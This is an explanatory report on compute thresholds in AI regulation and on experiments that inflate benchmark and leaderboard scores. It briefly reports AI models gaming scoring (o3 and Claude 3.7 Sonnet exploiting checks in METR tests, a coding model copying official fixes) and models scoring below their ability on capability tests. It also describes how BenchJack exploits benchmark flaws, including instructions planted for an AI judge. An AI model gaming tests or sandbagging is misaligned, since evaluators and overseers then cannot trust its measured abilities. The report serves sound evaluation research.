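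Distillation makes by far the largest difference. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects experiments on distillation and related ways of reusing models, and estimates that a developer can match an existing model with as little as about a tenth of the compute. It describes a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model that falls below the threshold. Fenwick doubts, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, that this would work in the EU, because Article 51(1)(a) also covers any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, regardless of how much compute it used. The regulator would then have to measure the student's capabilities, the harder task that the compute threshold was supposed to postpone.

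Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could either apply the duties to every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. A fixed tenfold cut would be crude, since the compute savings in the experiments they cite range from 60 to 98 per cent. They also examine model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model, saving 20 to 76 per cent. The Commission's guidelines, issued after they wrote, require developers to count the compute used to produce any parameters they build on.

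These papers show what a developer could exploit, but not that any developer has done so to stay under a legal threshold. Smaller models are also faster and cheaper to run, and Meta distilled two of its Llama 4 models from a larger one for that reason.

### Seven principles for accounting

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a stricter approach. Their example of narrow accounting is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. The figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which the developer had distilled some of V3's abilities. No regulatory threshold was at stake, but the case illustrates how far a total can fall when it covers only the last stage of a project. They recommend that regulators:

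1. count all the compute and technical costs of a project, including teacher models, data preparation and discarded versions;
2. exclude open resources that the developer obtained free from others;
3. exclude work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security risks;
4. accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical;
5. require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption;
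6. set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that passing either one triggers the duties;
7. update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

Excluding open resources would create a loophole if a developer could publish a half-finished model and then leave its training compute out of the count. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released within, say, six months before the project began. They treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that companies can't stay below the threshold by splitting a project between them.

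The Commission's later guidelines match some of this. They allow estimates, ask for documentation and exclude safety testing. But they require developers to count any compute that directly changes the model's parameters, so training a model to refuse criminal requests adds to the total. Casper and colleagues would exempt such training if it had no other effect. The Commission's position on failed experiments is closer to that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that recommends leaving out discarded branches of development. Casper and colleagues consider this a loophole.

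Counting everything also has drawbacks. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a company's basic research may serve many models without clearly belonging to any one of them. A company that distils ten small models from one teacher would have to count the teacher's compute towards each of them, even though some may be quite weak. A regulator that adopted the broader count would also cover more models without changing the threshold in the law. If it had chosen 10^25 with pre-training figures in mind, it would have to reconsider that threshold.

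### Modification by another firm

Under the EU AI Act guidelines, a company that modifies a model someone else trained becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains.

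The criterion applies only to firms other than the model's original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that further development by the original developer always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. That developer has to keep a running total of training compute and notify the Commission if later training takes the model past 10^25 FLOP.

An outside firm's duties normally cover only its own modification. It must document the change, have a copyright policy and summarize the data it added. But if it modifies a systemic-risk model and passes the one-third compute threshold, it takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

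Because the criterion is a fraction of the original model's training compute, firms can make larger unregulated modifications to larger models. A firm that starts from a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can use another 9 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it, nearly enough to train a systemic-risk model from scratch, and still count as an ordinary customer.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower limit for counting fine-tuning, at 15 per cent of the original compute, whether a developer spends it at once or in instalments. They derive it from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2 per cent fall in loss, which they take as the smallest improvement that a tester could reliably detect, requires

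0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4 per cent more. By the same formula, an increase of one-third lowers the loss by about 4 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the extra compute is of the same kind as in pre-training. Specialised training can achieve much more with the same amount. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that the additional reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, its probable base model. With that training and more computing time for each answer, the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent. An outside firm able to make a similar improvement would stay far below one-third, and even below 15 per cent. A lower fraction would catch more of these cases but would also bring in many firms that make routine adaptations,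 whereas the Commission intends the duties to fall on modifiers only in exceptional circumstances.

### Moving compute from training to use

A developer can also make a system more capable by having it do more computation when it answers a question. For example, the system can write a hundred answers to a problem and pick the best. This computation, called inference, doesn't count toward a training compute threshold.

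Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can use about one-hundredth of the training compute and keep the same performance if it raises inference compute per request to between 100 and 1,000 times the usual level. By this estimate, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25. Most abilities level off beyond that point, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction in training compute.

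The estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. The exchange is also expensive, because the developer or customer pays the extra cost on every request. It makes most sense for a small number of valuable tasks, and a company that serves millions of people would usually do better to train a larger model. According to the 2025 paper *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute unless researchers first spent considerable time finding out how.

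Regulators would struggle to count inference compute toward the threshold. A developer can state a model's training compute once, but its inference compute depends on the customer and the question. The same model might fall below the threshold when it drafts an email and above it when it spends a night on a mathematical proof. Pistillo and Villalobos nevertheless recommend accounting for above-normal inference. This would require a rule based on the system's permitted or expected use, and a developer could change that use after release.

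### Why the proxy has weakened

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, according to an analysis by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. Counting all training compute therefore gave much the same figure as counting pre-training alone. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took only around 1 per cent as much compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model.

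Reasoning training has changed this. Epoch AI estimates that developers were increasing the compute they used for it tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. For DeepSeek R1-Zero, which learned to reason mainly by trial and error, this training used only a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, but raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent.

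The EU total includes reasoning training but gives each operation the same weight as one in pre-training. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 9 × 10^23 for reasoning, its total is 9.9 × 10^24. Its model could be far more capable than that of a competitor that used 1.1 × 10^25 on pre-training alone, but only the competitor would have to notify the Commission. A regulator could weight reasoning more heavily, but Epoch AI points out that researchers poorly understand how much each kind of compute contributes and how the kinds interact. For instance, the value of reasoning training depends on the strength of the base model.

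Tools also weaken the link between training compute and capability. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives a language model access to files and other software, which makes it much more useful for programming without further training. Epoch AI concludes that periodically changing the threshold would probably not be enough, because the training process itself keeps changing. It still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear where developers use the most compute, which supports keeping compute as one way to find models to examine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the objections about algorithmic efficiency, inference and distillation, so the basic criticisms have changed little since Hooker's essay.

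### Models on the wrong side of the line

Biological models are the usual example of models that may be risky despite modest compute. ESM3, for instance, is a language model trained on large amounts of biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. Such models can help researchers design useful proteins, but some worry that they could also be used to design harmful ones. Cohere observes that biological models have typically used less compute than large language models. To account for this, the rescinded US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that mainly use biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

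Heim and Koessler, who mention ESM3, are unsure whether a special compute threshold for biological models makes sense. There is little research on scaling laws for such models. Data quality matters more for more specialised biological tools than for general models, and these tools need about 100 times less compute, so a special threshold could bring in a large number of laboratories. Cohere adds that a developer could keep the share of biological data low enough to avoid the category. ESM3 is therefore the type of model that a general compute threshold may miss, and its compute figure isn't enough to determine whether it is dangerous.

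Each year, a fixed compute threshold also wrongly flags more ordinary models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 of them above 10^26. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fourfold a year since 2010. If that continued, it would grow 256-fold in four years, and a model just above 10^25 would by then be quite ordinary.

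The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission interprets this as a level that rises over time. The Act's compute threshold, however, stays fixed until someone changes it. An ordinary model from 2028 would exceed the threshold and be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, even though it would not meet the definition. Its developer would have to contest the classification.

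The Commission can move the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It kept the figure at 10^25 in its July 2025 guidelines. It could also change what developers count by amending the guidelines, without changing the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

There are reasons to move the compute threshold in either direction. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a dangerous capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the same improvements let smaller companies train capable models, so a lower threshold would burden more of them and give the regulator more work. Heim and Koessler would also raise the threshold if society became better at coping with the risks. They argue that cheaper chips are a weaker reason to change it than the Act suggests,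 because a fall in price changes how many developers can afford 10^25 FLOP but not what a model trained with that amount can do.

### Adding or replacing triggers

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and would use an index of several measures instead of compute alone. A percentile adjusts as the technology advances. But if the rule covers the top 5 per cent and companies release 200 models, ten receive scrutiny regardless of how many are dangerous. If companies also release 200 minor variants, the number rises to 20 even though the top models are the same. Developers also couldn't be sure before training whether a model would be covered, since that would depend on what their competitors released. As with any composite score, developers could game the index by concentrating on whichever component is easiest to change.

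Capability tests measure something closer to risk than training compute does. Heim and Koessler would use them after the compute filter, not instead of it, because the tests come late and small changes in wording can alter the results. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also very difficult, because a tester who fails to get dangerous information out of it may have asked in the wrong way.

Adding a cost threshold makes it harder for a developer to stay under a compute threshold by spending money on something else. Casper and colleagues give the example of training data, which people can write at high cost with almost no compute, or a model can generate cheaply with a lot of compute. The effect depends on whether the law covers models that exceed either threshold or only those that exceed both. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with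 more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, so a developer could have avoided this main test by staying below either figure. Under the proposal by Casper and colleagues, it would have to stay below both. The amount of compute that a fixed dollar threshold allows also grows as chips improve. Heim and Koessler report that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every two years.

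California's later law combines developer revenue with compute. Revenue is easier to audit than FLOP and indicates who can afford heavier duties, but it reveals little about the model. A young company with billions from investors and few customers could train a frontier model and stay under the $500 million revenue threshold. User numbers help identify the most widely used models, as Heim and Koessler note, but only after release.

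Applying the duties to the developer as a whole would remove some of the accounting problems. Epoch AI mentions this option because a regulator would no longer need to decide which computation belongs to which model. An unreleased teacher model and its students would all fall under the same supervision. Casper and colleagues likewise suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of closely related models. The regulator would still need a figure, such as total compute or research spending, to decide which developers to cover, and would have to decide when subsidiaries and partners count as one company. It would also need a way to choose which of a developer's models to test first.

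## Experiments that change a score without changing the system's ability

Anyone who uses test scores to decide which models need attention must assume that the scores depend on what the models can do. Several research teams have tested this assumption by trying to change a score without changing the system.

### High scores without solving a task

Many recent benchmarks test AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley described an audit of eight of these benchmarks. The team's automated agent solved none of the tasks, so it should have scored zero on all eight. Buntz reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026) that it scored 100 per cent on five benchmarks, roughly 100 per cent on a sixth, about 98 per cent on GAIA, a test of general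 assistance, and 73 per cent on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer.

The team's own paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in May. It describes BenchJack, a program that directs an AI coding agent to look for weaknesses in a benchmark. The agent first reads the benchmark's code to find where a model's output reaches the scoring program. It then searches for design flaws, and finally writes and refines an exploit, a way to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official starting point and use only information and actions available to a model during a test. Without these conditions, the researchers could simply have edited the results and learned nothing about the benchmark.

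The paper covers ten benchmarks, with 8,614 tasks in total, and doesn't include GAIA. BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten and near-perfect scores on nine, including OSWorld. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit worked on every task in one part of the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, where models must fix real bugs in published software, a nine-line file got almost every task marked as solved.

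Wang and colleagues sort the weaknesses into eight classes. The last column of the table shows how many benchmarks had a main exploit enabled by each class. Some benchmarks are counted twice because the exploit relied on two flaws.

| Design flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scoring program share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the scoring | 4 |
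| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference answers during the test | 2 |
| Code execution | The scoring program runs code that the agent supplied | 2 |
| Instructions to the judge | A language model marks the answers, and an answer can contain instructions to it | 0 |
| Weak text matching | A loose comparison accepts answers that merely contain the right words | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scoring program checks something easier than success at the task | 1 |
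| Unverified results | The scoring program accepts results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires | 0 |

BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws, but this total is a poor guide to how far someone could inflate a score. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one that affects the whole benchmark matters more than dozens that each affect a single task. The total is also less certain than the scores. Wang and colleagues point out that a reported flaw is hard to verify, whereas anyone can run an exploit and see what score it gets.

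Repairs worked well on some benchmarks and badly on others. After a coding agent had patched each benchmark once, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched the patched versions for new exploits, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained easy to exploit. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs, since a patch can't do much if the agent and the scoring program run in the same process. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of patching and searching brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10 per cent. On two of these, OSWorld and WebArena, a test of using websites, BenchJack found no remaining exploits, though a better search might.

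The experiment gives an upper limit on how much of a score could be false. It doesn't estimate how much of any published score is false, because BenchJack was used only to find exploits and could study the scoring code in advance. A model in an ordinary test is told to do the task, and the tester may read its work afterwards.

### Adding votes to a leaderboard

Some leaderboards have no scoring program to attack, because they rank models by the votes of visitors. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a number of points such that the chance of A beating B is

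1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is A's lead over B in points. With a lead of 20 points, A should win about 53 per cent of the time. Models with neighbouring ranks are often close together, so a modest number of extra votes can reverse their order.

To rig the ranking, a voter has to know which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the words in models' answers and found that, with well-chosen prompts, it could recognise a target model more than 95 per cent of the time. Starting from about 1.7 million real votes, they then simulated an attacker who submits prompts, votes for the target whenever the classifier detects it, and otherwise abstains. The models stayed the same, so the added votes caused the changes in rank.

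| Simulated change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because the target model seldom appears. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took about 66 prompts per vote. Models at the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer genuine votes to outweigh.

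*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this waste by using every comparison. If the model just above the target loses to a third model, its points fall, and the target may overtake it without taking part in the comparison. In one of the paper's simulations, about 27,000 ordinary new votes raised Microsoft's Phi-3-small by one place, while rigged votes raised it by 15. The ordinary votes serve as a control for how much the rank would have drifted anyway. The paper reports that a few hundred rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. It counts every comparison as a vote, so its figures correspond to the prompts in the table, not the votes.

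*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that if 10 per cent of votes are of poor quality, models can move by up to five places in the ranking. This happens whether the voters are trying to promote a model or just don't care which answer is better.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a public set of over 100,000 votes on 55 models to test other ways to raise a model's rank. Adding as many as 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by up to 20 places, and a rise of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000. They also showed that an attacker can raise a model's rank without casting any false votes.

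One way to raise a model's rank without improving it is to enter copies of another model. Suppose models A, B, C and D meet equally often. A wins 50 per cent of its comparisons with B, 80 per cent with C and 40 per cent with D, an average of 56.7. B wins 50 per cent against A, 60 per cent against C and 70 per cent against D, an average of 60, so it ranks above A. If someone enters an exact copy of C, A's average rises to 62.5 while B's stays at 60, and A overtakes B although neither model has changed. In the simulation, adding ten copies of the model that helped most moved one model from 19th place to 4th, although most gains were between one and seven places.

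Another way to raise a model's rank is to choose the prompts. An attacker who knows that a model does well in some language can submit many prompts in that language and vote honestly on each, but the mix of prompts then no longer resembles what most visitors ask. Extra prompts in Hungarian moved a version of Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Combining copied models with selected prompts raised one model by 45 places, the largest gain, but only nine models gained more than ten.

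Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to the number already cast. A change that takes 2,000 votes in their data would take about 100,000 on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes. LMArena's separate rankings for coding and search are much closer in size to the dataset used in the study.

Attackers may find it even easier to identify models on leaderboards for image generators. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) picked the right model out of 19 about 87 per cent of the time without choosing the prompts, compared with about 5 per cent for random guessing. With prompts selected to bring out the differences between models, they reached almost 99 per cent. They didn't simulate the effect on a ranking.

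### How the operators responded

Huang and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues contacted it that September. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast users could vote and some detection of malicious users. It also discarded votes when an answer named the model. In January 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, which checks that a visitor is human.

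These measures can make rigging expensive, though not impossible. Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking a site with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. If the site refused to count repeated prompts, the attacker would need to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. At that rate, the 206,000 prompts needed to move the fifth-placed model to first would cost about $450,000. The estimate applies better to an outsider than to the model's own developer, who could recognise its answers without a classifier, using company records or a hidden watermark.

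Huang and colleagues also tested whether an operator could detect attackers by their voting patterns. The test caught an attacker who voted at random on models other than the target, but missed one who followed the public ranking on those models and so voted like everyone else. The operator could catch the second attacker by publishing a slightly false ranking and looking for people whose votes matched it, but the more it altered the ranking, the less useful the ranking would be to honest readers.

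Fleisig and colleagues know of no protection in current use against copied models or selected prompts. When they gave more weight to wins by models that do well overall, the largest gain from copied models fell from 15 places to 8. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so rankings did not become more stable in general.

All of these results come from simulations on past votes. For ethical reasons, nobody tried to change a model's rank on the live site, so the results don't show how quickly an operator would notice an attack and remove the votes.

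### Choosing favourable settings

A score can also change without a deliberate attack. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, has measured how much the results depend on ordinary choices about the test.

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, varying the wording of the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, but Epoch AI states that the differences were not statistically significant. The benchmark has only 198 questions, and scores varied by a similar amount between runs with the same setup. With a true average of 77 per cent, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 3 points between single runs. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless presents the range as an effect of configuration.

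Random variation helps a developer who runs the test several times and reports the best result. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will on average be about 3 points above the model's true score.

The harness makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Harnesses differ in the instructions and tools they give the model, and a model with better tools can fix more bugs. According to Epoch AI, weaker models are especially sensitive to the choice of harness. If each developer uses its own harness, a ranking may therefore make the models look more alike than they would with a common one.

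Scores also depend on how the tester accesses the model. The company MiniMax reports a gain of 23 points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service conversations, from using its own interface instead of the standard one. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 hosting companies, and according to The Decoder, scores ranged from below 40 per cent to around 80 per cent. Much of the gap came from faults such as refused requests and answers that broke off early. Epoch AI counted these as wrong answers here, although it normally removes such errors before publishing a score.

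Developers can choose among these settings freely because a benchmark's name usually specifies little more than the questions and the correct answers. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond, none of them the official version, and found that each used a different prompt and that their default temperatures were 0, 0.5 or 1. Even the set of questions can vary. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of difficulties with the test infrastructure. If a model solved 70 per cent of the 477 and would have failed all the rest, its score on the full set would be 66.8 per cent.

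Most of these choices also have a good technical defence. A developer who uses its own interface can argue that the standard one understates what the model can do, and it may well be right. Epoch AI itself recommends a common harness for comparing models, and the leading commercial products for finding out what the best systems can achieve. A developer can therefore choose whichever of these purposes gives it the higher score.

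Whether this counts as gaming depends on what readers take the score to mean. If a developer sells a model with a good harness, a higher score with that harness reflects something customers will get, though it is weaker evidence about the model alone. If the developer has tuned the harness to the benchmark, customers may not benefit from whatever raised the score. In its own tests, Epoch AI uses each model's default temperature and no standing instructions, which makes it harder for a developer to benefit from special settings.

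The same choices can keep a score low when a high score would bring scrutiny. Published tests have also found that some models can themselves score below their ability on capability tests.

### Evidence from real scores

At least one published score depended on the kind of flaw that the Berkeley team exploited. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model, claimed 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues report that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official repairs from the software's change history, which was accessible in the test environment. Without those answers the score would have been about 61 per cent, though the model might have solved some of those problems without copying. According to The Decoder, the model attracted a lot of attention in the days before an outside developer pointed out the flaw.

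Nobody has shown that the company intended this, and models can find such shortcuts on their own. Wang and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30 per cent of runs. A model's published result therefore depends partly on how the tester scores those runs.

Other evidence suggests that large distortions are not routine. Epoch AI found that the GPQA Diamond scores developers report match those from its own standardised runs. Developers can influence that test less than one that uses a harness, so the result may not hold for SWE-bench. Chatbot Arena said in 2025 that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. This is weaker evidence, because an attacker who copied the public ranking went undetected in the simulation.

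These experiments therefore show how large a distortion is possible, but not how common distortion is. Estimating its frequency requires records of what developers submit to leaderboards, particularly because a developer can raise its score by submitting selectively, without tampering with the votes or the scoring program.

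## Statistical audits of public leaderboards

In *selective submission*, a developer tests several versions of a system privately and publishes only the best score, which can still be accurate. Most of the evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), because researchers could spot private versions on the site while visitors were voting on them.

### How votes become ratings

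Arena rates models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make its visitors' votes most probable. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one. If Arena ranked models by their average wins, a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, sets out assumptions that the fit relies on. The comparisons must be a representative sample. Preferences must be consistent, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. A chain of comparisons must also connect every model to every other. Visitors' habits can make the sample unrepresentative. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators found in May 2026 that voters in one type of comparison favoured the answer on the left, and they added a term to the fit to correct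 for this.

A rating also contains random error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. For a model that wins half its comparisons, the standard error of its win rate after n votes is 0.5/√n. Near 50 per cent, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating's standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. These estimates exclude ties and the uncertainty in the opponents' ratings.

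Arena now shows this uncertainty as a *rank spread* beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. If models A, B and C have ratings of 1500, 1490 and 1470, each plus or minus 12, A could be 1st or 2nd, B anywhere from 1st to 3rd, and C 2nd or 3rd. But if a developer picked a version because it had scored well, that version's interval is centred too high.

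### Private versions, sampling and removals

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private versions, they also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site in early 2025, including models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. The small company Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

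Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones. Their data confirmed that sampling rates differed widely. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3 per cent. Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that it had silently retired by cutting their sampling rate to almost nothing. Retired models are no longer compared with new ones, which weakens the chain of comparisons that the ranking's statistical fit depends on.

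Comparisons also give developers useful data on what visitors ask. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data in the study, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received about 30 per cent. To measure the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on a fixed amount of material, varying the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

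In its reply, Arena notes that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that a language model judges the answers, so the gain might be smaller among human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard results correlate at 98.6 per cent with Arena's. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on similar prompts, since such training can weaken it.

Arena also denies favouring large companies. It published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and it allows any developer to test as many versions as the site has room for. It had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Part of the disagreement is about which models count as open. Arena objected that open models had 40.9 per cent of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8 per cent. In the audit's own figures, fully open-source models have 8.9 per cent and open-weight models 29.7 per cent, a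 total of 38.6 per cent.

### What the best of many adds

Suppose a developer tests k versions of a model that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true ability, μ, plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The errors of any two versions have correlation ρ, because the versions share some of their luck. The score of version v is then

S_v = μ + σ√ρ × F + σ√(1 − ρ) × ε_v

where F is the luck that all the versions share and ε_v is the luck of version v alone, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. Choosing the best version can't affect F, which is the same for all of them and averages zero. It simply selects the largest ε. On average, the published score therefore exceeds the true ability by

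σ√(1 − ρ) × m_k

where m_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. For k = 27 this is about 2.0. With ρ = 0.46, the inflation is 0.73 × 2.0, or about 1.5σ. With ρ = 0.92, it is 0.28 × 2.0, or about 0.6σ.

| Versions tested (k) | Inflation if ρ = 0 | Inflation if ρ = 0.46 | Inflation if ρ = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.41σ | 0.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.13σ | 0.44σ |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 1.5σ | 0.6σ |
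| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.84σ | 0.71σ |

On a fixed benchmark, the correlation between versions' scoring errors (ρ) can be high because all the versions answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes. On Arena, different visitors judge each version on different prompts, so ρ should be close to zero. With a standard error of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would score about 13 points too high, and the highest-scoring of 50 about 14. Arena's own simulation gives a similar figure of about 11 points for 50 versions.

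Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their own simulation, about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for 10 versions in another. The operators replied in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends on a variance the researchers chose and mixes random error with real differences between versions. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a σ of about 27 points. That is more than four times the random error after 3,000 votes, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences.

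Two tests on the live site are consistent with this. The researchers entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the two entries. Each rating had a margin of about 21 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. They also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so voters probably preferred one version, though a single pair is weak evidence.

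The source of the gain matters because new votes correct only for luck. If the site adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, 60 per cent of the original inflation remains. If it adds 27,000, 10 per cent remains. A version that visitors really prefer keeps its lead. Arena sees nothing wrong with this because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

### The Llama 4 entry and later changes at Arena

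Arena's voters may prefer a version of a model for reasons that have little to do with general quality. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out that they tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted on Willison's blog, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and had not interpreted the rules as Arena expected. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and added the downloadable version of the model to the site.

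Fresh votes couldn't have solved this problem, because voters would still have been rating the customised version. The case fits LeCun's remark, cited earlier, that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

Meta's gain from its 27 private tests is unknown. Yang and Chen (2026) write in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that Meta released the best of the 27 versions. But Singh and colleagues could see only that the versions existed, not their final scores, and Meta may also have weighed cost, speed or results on other tests when choosing which to release.

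Arena has changed several of its rules since the audit. The table compares the audit's findings with Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Practice | Audit, to April 2025 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of private versions | As many as 27 from one developer | Any developer may test several; no stated maximum |
| Scores of private versions | Developers could keep them secret | Arena still reports them only to the developer |
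| Votes from before release | Counted towards the public score | Score stays "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive |
| Match with the released model | No guarantee | Developers of early-release models must confirm in writing that the versions are identical |
| Sampling of public models | Highest daily rates from 3.3 to 34 per cent | Usually equal, with some adjustments |
| Removal of models | 205 silently retired | Public list of retired models |

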